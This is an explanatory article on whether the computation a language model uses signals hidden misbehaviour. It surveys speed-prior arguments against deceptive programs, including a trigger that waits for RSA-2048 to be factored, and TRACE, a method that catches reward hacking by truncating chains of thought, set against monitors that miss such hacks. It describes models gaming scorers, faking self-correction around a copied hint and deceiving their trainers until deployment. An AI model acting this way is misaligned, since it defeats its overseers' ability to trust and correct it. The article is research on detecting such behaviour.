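# Computation as a sign of hidden misbehaviour in learned programs

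## Programs, computation and misbehaviour

Two language models can do very different amounts of computation to reach the same answer. Some AI safety researchers hope that an unusual amount will reveal behaviour the developers did not want, such as cheating on a test or hiding a goal. Others doubt that computation is a reliable sign of such behaviour.

Language models that solve about the same number of problems can write very different amounts of text. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on the same 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 82.0% of them at its medium setting, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 82.5%, one problem more, at its maximum setting. But GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 3,177 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 83,585, about 26 times as many. Du and colleagues chose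 problems on which models differ widely in length, so the gap on an ordinary test would probably be smaller. Models from the same company can also differ. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.0%, but Opus 4.6 wrote nearly four times as much.

We can infer very little from this difference alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may check its answers more often, follow more dead ends, or spend some of its tokens on something other than the problem. GPT-5.4 may be more capable, may have seen some of the problems in training, or may have a way to reach the answer without doing the work. Du and colleagues were measuring cost and don't accuse either model of misbehaviour. Suspecting misbehaviour from a difference in computation requires a further argument, which depends on what sort of thing a trained model is.

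### Learned programs

A neural network, the type of system behind today's language models, contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what it does with an input. Training starts from a more or less random set, runs the network on tasks, scores the results, shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction raises the score, and repeats this a great many times. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay on AI alignment, treats a large network as a short program and training as a search through possible programs for one that does well. In this sense, a learned program is the procedure that a trained model carries out, which was found by a training process rather than written by a person.

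Measured performance, the score a program gets from the training or test procedure, guides that search. This score may differ from how well the program did the task its developers had in mind, and it cannot distinguish between programs that earn the same score in different ways. This is especially clear for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that training which rewards only correct final answers puts no pressure on the working except to help produce those answers. The working can therefore contain things the developers would have penalised in an answer, including an intention to misbehave.

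### Where the computation goes

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token costs one pass through a fixed stack of layers. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) splits the cost of a pass into two parts. For a model with N parameters and L layers, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one token is

2N + 4TLdh

where T is the number of tokens in the context, h is the number of attention heads in each layer (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) and d is the size of each head. The first part never changes. The second grows with the length of the text. Take, for illustration, a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 heads of size 128. The fixed part comes to 14 billion operations, and every thousand tokens of context add about half a billion more. So the cost of a token is roughly constant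 over a short answer, and it doubles only after about 27,000 tokens.

That leaves two main sources of variation: how many tokens the model writes, and how much of each pass matters to the answer.

The number of tokens is much easier to observe. Most of the variation in it comes from the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The tokens in that text are called reasoning tokens, and their number is a common measure of computation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, explains that customers who use the company's models through its programming interface cannot see these tokens, though the tokens take up room in the model's context and customers pay for them. An outsider may therefore know how many reasoning tokens a model wrote without being able to read them.

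Token counts are a misleading measure of computation when one model does more arithmetic per token than another. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.4. If it used about 26 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fixed part of the arithmetic would be roughly equal for the two models, and they would differ only in the amount of text. Comparing two runs of the same model avoids this problem.

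It is harder to establish how much of each pass matters. The model runs all its layers for every token, whether or not the answer needs them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that, in the models it examined, the later half of the layers did not build further on the intermediate results of earlier ones, and that the models did not process harder inputs more deeply. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth across model sizes, training methods and levels of task difficulty, though in open models of at most 32 billion parameters. A model can evidently do a lot of arithmetic that contributes little.

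The length of a chain of thought is also an unreliable sign of the work behind an answer, according to Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, because a model may write a long and sensible-looking chain around an answer it took from somewhere else.

Computation available is the most that a program could use on a task. The size of the network, its number of layers and the limit on how many tokens it may write all bound this amount. Computation used is the processing that goes into the program's output. A model that may write 100,000 tokens but answers after 3,000 has used a small part of the computation available to it. On easy tasks, a program has much more computation available than it uses. Token counts only approximate computation used, and they overestimate it whenever part of the text doesn't contribute to the answer.

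### Serial and parallel computation

A total also leaves out the order in which the operations happen. Computation is parallel when its parts can run at the same time, and serial when each step needs the result of the step before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long sequence of deductions. Many easy puzzles together may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

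The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, does a lot of computation in parallel but little in sequence. Within one pass, information can move through only as many sequential steps as there are layers. A longer input adds tokens to process in parallel but no more steps. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the way to get more steps is to write a token and feed it back in as input, so a model that writes a thousand tokens carries information through a thousand passes in sequence.

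Suppose a model is given a list of shuffles of five cups and asked for the final order. Each shuffle is simple, but its result depends on the arrangement the previous one left. A model that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle can handle a list of any length, but one that has to answer at once has only its layers to work with and will fail on a long enough list. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this limit. Without a chain of thought, a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The chain of thought supplies the serial steps that the network otherwise lacks. A result from He and colleagues applies to models that already exist. If the chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on its content, such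 as filler, accuracy can be no higher than the best that a fixed-depth circuit could reach, however the developers trained the model.

These results concern what happens as problems grow, so they do not establish how much reasoning a particular model can fit into one pass. Liu and colleagues also note that a problem can be serial in general even if most cases that come up in practice can be solved, or approximated well enough, by a parallel method.

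So only some misbehaviour would need written tokens. Korbak and colleagues argue that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought, so an elaborate plan should leave some trace there. A simple decision might fit inside a single pass and add no tokens. They also acknowledge that a chain of thought may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that newer designs that reason by passing along numbers instead of words may not need to put any of it into text.

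### Reward hacking and deception

Misbehaviour here means anything a program does that its developers did not want. The definition is deliberately broad and covers idling as well as sabotage. The debate over computation is mostly about two forms of misbehaviour.

Reward hacking is getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring or the environment without doing the intended task. For example, if a call centre pays its staff for every call they close, an employee might hang up on a difficult caller because that counts as closing the call. In AI training, the flaw, or loophole, may be an answer leaked in the material the model receives or a test that passes wrong solutions. Wang and colleagues cite an AI system that was meant to make code for graphics chips run faster. It achieved an apparent hundredfold speed-up by exploiting the evaluation code to bypass the check that the results were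 correct.

A deceptive program behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Some authors call this scheming. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of earlier writing on the subject, gives the example of a worker who does a task well for the boss in the hope of impressing the boss's own superior and eventually being promoted to the boss's job. The employer would find nothing wrong with the work. Unlike a reward-hacking program, which gets a score it has not earned, a deceptive program may earn its score in full, so evaluators cannot tell from the score why it did well.

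### Speed and simplicity priors

If many programs earn the same score, something other than the score must determine which one training produces. Researchers call a consistent tendency of this kind a prior. Among programs that perform equally well, a simplicity prior favours the one with the shorter description, and a speed prior favours the one that uses less computation. These priors can conflict. For example, a program could multiply numbers below a thousand by looking up each product in a stored table or by working it out digit by digit. A speed prior favours the table, which is quick to use but very long to write down, while a simplicity prior favours the digit-by-digit method, which is slower to run but short to write down. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists several definitions of speed: the average number of steps over all inputs, the maximum number of steps on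 any input, the total number of gates in a circuit, and the circuit's depth. The choice of definition matters because running a second calculation alongside the first adds gates but may not add depth.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about how a misbehaving program's computation compares with a baseline, the computation expected from a well-behaved program on the same task. One view is that a deceptive program must compute more than the baseline because it has to carry out the deception as well as the task, so training that penalises computation would tend to select against it. Another is that a reward-hacking program computes less because it takes a shortcut, and that it will be detectable because it still collects its reward when its reasoning is cut short. A third is that neither difference is reliable, because honest programs also vary in how much they compute, and misbehaviour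 can require more computation, less or about the same, depending on the case.

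## The case that extra computation reveals misbehaviour

One view is that a deceptive program must compute more than an honest one because deception requires extra reasoning. Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, described the hope that a training process that penalises time might leave deceptive programs unable to deceive, since they need time to establish whether training is over. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, argued that both kinds of program have to plan how to score well, but the deceptive one must first deduce that it should score well, so its planning is "one step removed" from the goal that training rewards.

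Carauleanu and Hubinger both had doubts about this argument. Colognese (2022) defended it at greater length in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* and extended it from deception to misbehaviour in general.

### What counts as misbehaviour

Colognese treats computation as a limited resource that a program uses while it runs. He defines a program as misbehaving if it uses some of its computation to misbehave on at least one task. His examples include scheming to take over the world, checking whether training has ended, and "goofing off on the job". The definition excludes any behaviour that contributes to a good score, even if the developers did not want it.

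It follows almost directly from this definition that misbehaviour takes extra computation. Suppose two programs do the useful part of a task in the same way, using an amount of computation U, and one of them also misbehaves, using a further amount M. None of M improves the score, because the definition does not count computation that improves the score as misbehaviour. The two programs therefore get the same score, but the misbehaving one uses U + M and the other uses only U.

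Colognese says he added the exclusion partly to make the argument hold. He also thinks it is natural, because misbehaviour that raises the score suggests a flaw in the scoring. But the exclusion means that the argument doesn't cover reward hacking. A program that copies a leaked answer earns its score by copying, so the copying belongs to U, and it may need very little computation. Colognese's reasoning doesn't imply that such a program would exceed the baseline.

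Deception fits the definition better. Colognese argues that a deceptive program uses computation without improving its performance when it makes deceptive plans, checks whether it has been deployed or manipulates the training process. The good work it does in training doesn't count as misbehaviour, because that work raises its score. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests a reason to include idleness and deliberate dead ends too: deception is hard to define precisely, and it may be easier to eliminate a broader category that contains nearly all of it.

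According to the argument, a program that misbehaves uses more computation than an otherwise identical program that doesn't. But a program that uses more computation isn't necessarily misbehaving, since it may simply be inefficient.

### Maximum and average computation

A training process could favour economical programs in two ways. Under a maximum speed prior, it prefers, among programs of equal performance, the one with the least computation available on any given task. Under an average-case speed prior, it prefers the one that uses the least computation on average over a given distribution of tasks. Colognese argues that only the average-case prior reliably counts against misbehaviour, and he illustrates this with a sketch of two programs on four tasks. With some invented numbers, the comparison looks like this:

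| Task | Honest program | Misbehaving program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 (hardest) | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 55 | 70 |

Both programs solve all four tasks. A maximum speed prior cannot distinguish them, because both need 100 units of computation for the hardest task. A limit of 100 units leaves 80 to spare on the easiest task, and the misbehaving program uses 30 of those to misbehave. The average-case prior can distinguish the programs, because any computation used for misbehaviour on an easy task raises the average.

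How strongly the prior favours the honest program depends on how often the other program misbehaves. Suppose a program uses 50 extra units of computation to misbehave on one task in every ten thousand. This raises its average by 0.005 units, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the honest program's average of 55. The prior still gives the honest program more weight, but only slightly. If a program misbehaves only in deployment, the only extra computation it uses in training is what it needs to plan ahead or to recognise that training is still going on.

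Colognese points out that if developers check for deception during training, a deceptive program will probably need extra computation to avoid the checks. Inspection and a speed prior would then reinforce each other, even if neither was enough alone.

### Computational annealing

Colognese next proposes a theoretical procedure by which a training process could find the program with the lowest average. He calls it computational annealing, by analogy with the treatment of metals.

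The procedure starts from a fixed distribution of training tasks and a pass mark for good performance. For any amount of computation C, let P(C) be the set of all programs that use at most C on average over those tasks. Raising C can only add programs to this set. In the example above, the honest program belongs to P(55), but the misbehaving one first appears in P(70).

The search begins with a small C. If no program in P(C) reaches the pass mark, C rises slightly and the search continues in the larger set. It stops when it finds a program that passes. If C rose slowly enough for the search to keep up, this program will probably use about the least average computation of any that could pass. In the example, the search would stop at 55 with the honest program, before reaching 70.

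If C jumped from 50 to 75, both programs would enter the set together and the search might return either. C therefore needs to rise in steps smaller than the extra computation the misbehaviour needs, which nobody knows in advance. Colognese suggests a quicker version in which C first rises fast until some program passes, then falls slowly until none does, and then rises again more slowly than before. To reach higher performance, the developers could repeat the procedure with a higher pass mark.

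This is an idealisation, since no one can search P(C) directly for a large neural network. Colognese uses it as a basis for more practical proposals that limit or penalise how long a network runs. He also assumes that the path training takes has little effect on the final program, and he sets aside the simplicity prior that ordinary training already has.

Colognese also assumes that the amount a program computes during training is "proportional to its performance on the training tasks", and calls this assumption "reasonable". If each unit of useful computation adds k points of measured performance, an honest program with a score of S uses S/k units. A misbehaving program with the same score uses S/k + M, where M is the additional computation it needs. Colognese's diagram of the procedure shows the same pattern, with performance rising in proportion to computation for honest programs and each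 misbehaving program needing an additional amount.

If this were true, computation could be used to detect misbehaviour as well as to select against it. An evaluator who knew k could calculate the baseline from a program's score and attribute any computation above it to misbehaviour. Suppose one unit of computation yields one point. If a program scored 55 and used 70 units, the evaluator would attribute the extra 15 units to misbehaviour.

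But the calculation works only if k is the same for every program. An inefficient but well-behaved program that needs 80 units to score 55 would look worse than the misbehaving one. Proportionality is an empirical claim, and *OckBench* gives some reason to doubt that it holds across models, since it found that equally accurate models produce outputs of different lengths.

### The honest twin

Unlike detection, selection doesn't need proportionality. Colognese also hopes that the search space is diverse enough to contain an honest counterpart of every misbehaving program. The counterpart uses its computation in exactly the same way, except that it does nothing whenever the other program misbehaves.

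If such twins exist, the program that reaches the pass mark with the least average computation must be honest, at least on the training tasks. Suppose it misbehaved on some of them. Its twin would get the same score without the misbehaviour and so use less computation, which contradicts the assumption that the first program used the least. This holds however irregularly performance rises with computation.

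The argument fails without the twin. Suppose the only programs that pass are the misbehaving one, which uses 70 units, and the clumsy honest one, which uses 80. Computational annealing will stop at 70 and select the misbehaving program. The speed prior still penalises the misbehaviour, but no honest program uses less computation than the misbehaving one. Colognese acknowledges that nothing guarantees an honest result.

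A twin is easy to imagine when the misbehaviour is a separate routine that one could delete, but Hubinger describes a case in which it isn't separate. Some problems are so varied that a good program might search for a method of solving them instead of solving them directly. The fastest such search will settle on the method it can find soonest, which may not be the fastest to run. Carauleanu compares this to writing software, where the quickest way to write a program doesn't guarantee that the program will run quickly. Hubinger expects a fast search to favour methods that are simple to specify, and he thinks simple methods are more likely to be deceptive.

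This is a particular problem for the twin condition. The outer program contains no deceptive routine to delete, because the deception appears only in what the program finds while running. An honest counterpart would have to reject the deceptive method and keep searching, which could take more computation.

For this reason, Colognese thinks the fastest program is unlikely to be deceptive. Carauleanu suggests that a speed prior might still work if training can also adjust the inner search, since a time penalty would then restrain both the search and the methods it finds. Neither argument is conclusive. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* states a general conjecture that if a set of tasks can be solved without deception, the program that reaches a given performance with the least computation is not deceptive. The review warns that many arguments in this area lack formal proofs.

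### Three programs compared

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, which appeared in April 2022, about three months before Colognese's essay, takes a different approach by describing three specific programs and comparing the resources they need.

The essay first distinguishes two ways training might produce a deceptive program. A program might acquire a bad aim early, come to understand its situation later, and then deceive its trainers to protect that aim. Alternatively, training might favour deception from the start because a deceptive program has a shorter description than an honest one with the same score. The comparison addresses only the second possibility.

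Each of the three programs has an objective and searches for the action that best achieves it.

The fast honest program stores a method for working out what the current task rewards, and it pursues the objective this method gives. It is "honest" only in a limited sense, because that objective matches the reward in training but may still lead to bad behaviour in new situations.

The simple deceptive program contains a very simple objective unrelated to the task. On each task, it reasons that it could achieve this objective better in the outside world, that it must pass training to get there, and that it must therefore do whatever training rewards. It has no stored method for finding out what training rewards, so it must work this out each time before it can start the task.

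The fast deceptive program stores the simple objective, the method for working out what training rewards, and a test for choosing between them. In the essay's example, the program checks whether anyone has found the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors were unknown when the essay appeared. The trainers cannot fake a solution that they don't have, so the program behaves well throughout training and changes only after a solution appears.

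The essay assumes that all three programs have learned that they are in training and that an outside world exists, because this knowledge helps with prediction. They also use the same search routine. These shared costs cancel, which leaves the following differences from the fast honest program:

| Program | Difference in description length | Difference in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Simple deceptive | Adds the simple objective and a rule for combining the task with the outside world; saves the stored method | Adds working out what training rewards and planning for the outside world; saves applying the stored method |
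| Fast deceptive | Adds the simple objective and the deployment test | Adds running the deployment test |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so a simplicity prior, a speed prior or any mixture of them favours the honest program. But the deceptive program is slower by only one check. If the honest program takes a million steps and the check takes a hundred, the difference in running time is one part in ten thousand. A transformer runs all its layers whether or not it performs the check, so the total arithmetic might not differ at all.

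The essay concludes that deception of this type won't arise naturally in training, although it accepts that the margin is slight and that a program with a bad aim from earlier in training might still develop such a check. The conclusion therefore holds only if training responds to very small differences. An evaluator trying to detect the program from its computation would need to notice one check among the ordinary variation between runs.

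### Trading description length for time

The simple deceptive program is slower than the fast honest one, but its description is shorter if the stored method takes up more space than the simple objective and the combining rule together. In that case, training could favour either program, depending on how much weight it gives to speed and to a short description.

The essay expresses this weight as an exchange rate, g, which converts description length into time. Treat g as the number of steps that count as much as one bit of description (the essay admits that a real exchange rate probably wouldn't be this simple). Training favours the honest program when

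g × (bits the deceptive program saves) < (extra steps the deceptive program takes)

Suppose the honest program's stored method takes 500 bits, while the deceptive program's simple objective and combining rule take 100. The deceptive program saves 400 bits, but suppose it also takes 1,000 more steps on each task. The two programs tie if one bit counts as much as 2.5 steps. If one bit counts as much as five steps, the saving is worth 2,000 steps and the deceptive program wins. A stronger speed prior lowers g, the number of steps that one bit is worth, and so favours the honest program.

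No one has measured g for a real training process. The essay reframes the problem as whether storing a useful fact is more efficient than rediscovering it each time. It tentatively suggests that storing is usually more efficient, because searching for a fact involves considering wrong candidates. Its suggestive evidence is chess software. Programmers have steadily improved the rules of thumb in chess programs, and a program without a few years of these improvements would need vastly more computation to play as well. This is weak support, because people wrote those programs and the stored facts were about chess. The essay also describes the underlying intuition as vague.

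Some who expect deception accept that it takes more time. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* grants that deceptive models are slower and use more computation than genuinely aligned ones, but argues that they are also simpler and that training favours simplicity. Hubinger similarly cautions that once a prior includes any preference for simplicity, it is hard to know whether the honest program's speed advantage outweighs its longer description.

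Making the speed prior as strong as possible wouldn't solve this. When description length carries almost no penalty, the best program is a giant table that lists the right answer for every training task and is useless for anything else. In Hubinger's less extreme example, a program learns to predict how balls bounce around in a box. If the balls in training mostly hit their near neighbours, a speed prior favours a program that checks only for collisions between neighbours. That program saves time in training but fails once the balls begin to mix. So g must be low enough to rule out the simple deceptive program but high enough to preserve general methods, and it isn't certain that any value does both.

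Colognese proposes keeping the speed prior and testing separately whether programs can handle new tasks. One reader replied that most programs that passed would be the same tables with a few more entries. How well this works would depend on how varied the tests are. Hubinger likewise thinks sufficiently diverse training tasks would reduce the problem.

In the discussion beneath *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, one reader doubted that training could produce the general search routine with an interchangeable objective that all three programs contain. The reply was that a more realistic program would strengthen the argument, because an objective made of many rules of thumb takes more space to store.

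Another reader argued that a capable deceptive program would need almost no extra computation to work out what training rewards, since it has to understand the task anyway. But an honest program could then do the same, dropping the stored method and keeping only the instruction to find out what training rewards and do it. As with Colognese's twin, an honest program can copy any more efficient method that a deceptive program finds. The reader eventually agreed that the deceptive program would be either slower or longer.

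A third example was an AI system that guards diamonds and is trained by people who watch through cameras. It might learn to fool the cameras. The essay's defender in the discussion agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case, because the system is pursuing what the training process measures and has no second objective to pursue in secret. Colognese's definition also excludes this case.

Memory creates a problem for both essays. The simple deceptive program is slow because it repeats its reasoning on every task, but Hubinger points out that if it can save the conclusion, it only has to look it up afterwards. A deduction that takes 1,000 steps, spread over a million tasks, adds a thousandth of a step per task. The April essay accepts that a speed prior may have no real effect on a program that keeps memories between tasks, and recommends that developers avoid building such systems.

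## The case that too little computation reveals reward hacking

Colognese's argument leaves out reward hacking, which may need less computation than honest work. Wang and colleagues presented a detection method based on this idea in April 2026 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary from the German research centre where two of the researchers work, compares the cheating model to a student who already knows the answer and works backwards to justify it. The finished page may look normal, but if a teacher took it away after two lines, the student could still give the answer.

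Wang and colleagues call their method TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. (*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives the same name to an unrelated set of test cases.)

### Hacking that the text doesn't mention

The method assumes that a model hacks when exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task. If so, a hacking model needs less reasoning to earn its reward than an honest model does on the same problem.

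In some reward hacking, the model writes in its chain of thought that it is exploiting a loophole. Developers can look for this with a monitor, a second language model that reads the chain of thought and judges whether it shows cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures cheating by AI agents that use software tools, found an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which an agent exploited a loophole. In one episode, the agent noted that a checker only looked for certain numbers in a report, and decided to make up plausible ones. The other 28% contained no such rationale, so a monitor that looks for one would miss them.

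Wang and colleagues designed TRACE for this implicit kind of hacking, where the chain of thought reads like an honest attempt.

### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE starts with a response that earned a reward. The evaluator keeps only the first part of its chain of thought and adds markers that close the reasoning and open the answer, so the model has to answer at once. The evaluator then samples several answers, scores them with the scorer from training (including any loophole in it) and averages the scores. The evaluator repeats this at several cutoff points and plots the average reward against the percentage of the chain kept. The TRACE score is the area under this curve.

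For mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut and measured the fraction that earned the reward. For code, they sampled one program and measured the fraction of test cases it passed, but gave it full marks if it exploited a loophole in the scorer.

If the cuts fall at fractions f₁, f₂, … of the chain and the average rewards there are r₁, r₂, …, the area between two neighbouring cuts is

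(f₂ − f₁) × (r₁ + r₂) / 2

and the score is the sum of these areas. Suppose that two responses to the same problem are each 400 tokens long and both end with an answer that earns the reward. With invented numbers, their curves might look like this:

| Share of the chain kept | Hacking response | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
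| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRACE score | 0.90 | 0.275 |

For the hacking response, the first interval contributes 0.25 × (0.6 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.20, and the other three bring the total to 0.90. The honest response earns almost nothing until late in the chain, so its area is much smaller. The dip to 0.8 is realistic because each forced answer is a fresh attempt, and a mistake in the written reasoning can mislead a model that would have answered correctly a few lines earlier.

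The evaluator also needs a baseline. Wang and colleagues use the same model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning, assuming it wasn't yet hacking. If that average were 0.40, TRACE would flag the response that scored 0.90 and pass the one that scored 0.275. They describe this baseline as the normal effort on the easiest problems, presumably because those are the ones the model gets right before reinforcement learning. If the trained model needs even less of its reasoning on harder problems, they take this as a sign of a shortcut. A model that isn't hacking can also score above the baseline, for example if it keeps writing long after it has found the answer.

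### Early answering

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the technique of forcing an early answer to test whether a model's written reasoning influenced its answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They cut each chain after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer given after the complete chain. If the answers match at an early cut, the model probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest of the reasoning.

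The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

Lanham and colleagues used early answering to compare tasks and models, whereas TRACE scores each response. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) had already applied early answering to individual chains. The more distinctive change is that TRACE checks whether the early answer earns the reward, while Lanham and colleagues checked whether it matched the final answer.

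This matters when a loophole accepts many different answers. Suppose a faulty scorer rewards any negative number. A hacking model might answer −3 when its reasoning is first cut off, −20 at the second cut and −7 at the end. The original test would suggest that the reasoning was still affecting the answer. TRACE would give the response a high score, because all three answers earn the reward.

### Planted loopholes

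To test the method, Wang and colleagues needed models that they knew to be hacking, so they trained some. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, in sizes up to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics problems and programming exercises, and each had a loophole either in the prompt or in the scorer:

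| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number earns the reward |
| Code | A correct solution, with an instruction not to use it and to admit cheating if it does | Any program containing the word "else" earns the reward |

For each task, an honest model was first trained with no loophole available. A second model, called the hacking model, was then trained with the loophole until it earned more reward than the honest one.

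A hacking model may still solve some problems properly, so the researchers also had to label individual responses. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and ran the model again. If it now failed, they labelled the original response as hacked. For a loophole in the scorer, they rescored the same response with the flaw repaired. They call these counterfactual tests. Running them requires already knowing the loophole, so developers can't use them to find unknown ones.

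The hacked responses can look reasonable. One problem asked how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, and the disguised hint was 24. The model worked its way to −20, wrote that this was clearly incorrect, "re-evaluated" and arrived at 24. When the researchers cut its reasoning short, the model could already give the rewarded answer early on, even though the full response can read like honest self-correction.

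### Results against monitors

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors that read the whole chain of thought. The monitor for mathematics was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, and the one for code had 32 billion. The researchers scored each method by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hacked responses a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

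In the first experiment, the honest and hacking models answered the same prompts, with the same loopholes available. The researchers kept only the rewarded responses. TRACE did better than the monitors on both tasks and both types of loophole, and Wang and colleagues report gains of over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in code.

The monitor did especially badly when the mathematics scorer accepted negative numbers. In one response, the model reasoned to 22 and then answered −22. Its reasoning never mentioned the minus sign, so the monitor had little evidence of a hack. TRACE detected this kind of hack because the model also gave negative answers when its reasoning was cut off early.

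A second set of experiments looked for hacked responses from a single model that was given some problems with the loophole and some without, which is closer to what a developer would face. In the partial-loophole runs, the training data was also mixed. About a quarter of the training problems had the loophole when it was in the prompt, and half did when it was in the scorer.

| Setting | TRACE (F1) | Monitor (F1) |
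|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer in every training prompt | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Code, solution in every training prompt | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, loophole in part of the training data | Above 0.8 | Lower |

When only part of the data contained a loophole, the model learned to exploit it there, and TRACE still detected the hacked responses. This is encouraging because a real dataset may combine several sources, only one of which is faulty.

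The F1 score for code, 0.6, is much weaker. A detector with that score could, for example, miss 40% of the hacked responses and be wrong in 40% of its alarms. F1 also depends on how common hacking is. If half of the responses were hacked, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67. So 0.6 is useful only if hacked responses are fairly rare, although the monitor did far worse on the same material.

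The programming task itself may explain part of the weakness. The forced answer in code is a whole program, whereas in mathematics it is a number, which leaves the model little room to work anything out after the cut. The chains that Wang and colleagues print for the programming task are often short lists of steps, and the model may do much of the work while writing the program. An honest model could then pass many of the tests from an early cut. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which uses early answering to find out when a model has settled on an answer, mentions that even a short forced answer gives the model a few more passes in which to combine information, a smaller version of the same problem.

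Stronger monitors seem to help only up to a point, which partly answers the objection that Wang and colleagues used monitors that were too weak. They tried three sizes and found that larger monitors did better, though 72 billion parameters brought no great improvement over 14 billion. More recently, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with the much newer GPT-5.6-luna as monitors of models trained on faulty rewards. The newer model raised two detection scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12. It helped only when the chain of thought contained information about the rewarded behaviour.

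The strongest argument for TRACE over monitoring is that TRACE uses the model's own forced answers, so the evaluator doesn't need a monitor more capable than the model. Wang and colleagues found that stronger hacking models wrote more convincing chains of thought and were harder for the monitors to catch.

### Why length missed the hacking

Even if reward hacking takes less effort, counting reasoning tokens may not reveal it. Wang and colleagues found that the length of the chain of thought changed in similar ways during training for the hacking and honest models, as did a standard measure of how far each model had drifted from its starting point. But the TRACE score rose sharply when the hacking model began to hack and stayed flat for the honest one. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the hacking model's score rose again, while the honest model's fell as it came to rely more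 on its reasoning.

Training scored only the final answer, so a model that had learned to copy a hint was not penalized for writing more. The model still wrote derivations, and when one reached a different answer from the hint, the model changed its answer late in the chain to match the hint. TRACE measures how much of this text the model needed, whereas a token count includes all of it.

The hacking model used less reasoning effort, meaning it needed less of its reasoning to reach its answer, but it didn't necessarily use less computation in total.

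Later work also found that length didn't separate hacked responses from honest ones. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared the two kinds of response in mathematics at two points in training. The hacked responses were slightly longer on average at the first point (299 words against 288) and slightly shorter at the second (282 against 292). The number of sentences didn't separate them either.

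One exception in the original experiments was the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any chain of thought. Wang and colleagues left it out of that comparison because TRACE and a monitor both need a chain of thought to analyse, although a simple token count would have detected the exploit.

### Finding an unknown loophole

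TRACE might also help developers find a loophole they don't know about. Wang and colleagues sorted responses from a partial-loophole run into two groups by TRACE score alone, using a standard clustering algorithm. They then gave a language model samples from both groups and asked how the groups differed. It identified the disguised problem numbers. When they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the loophole.

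This would be very useful in practice, since a developer could repair the dataset and retrain. But the researchers told the language model that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", which is where they had put the loophole. A fairer test of discovery would leave that sentence out. The language model still had to recognise which group had the hints, so the TRACE scores had evidently sorted the responses well. Wang and colleagues present this only as a case study and expect real loopholes to be harder to extract.

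### Later tests

Wang, Pham and colleagues reran TRACE as a point of comparison for a method of their own. The lead author of TRACE was also on this team, so it isn't a fully independent replication. Their method calculates how the model's parameters would have to shift to make a given response more likely, compresses this into a short list of numbers, and sorts the responses into two groups. A language model then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which one contains the hacking. Their F1 scores, as percentages, were roughly as follows:

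| Task | TRACE | Monitor | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
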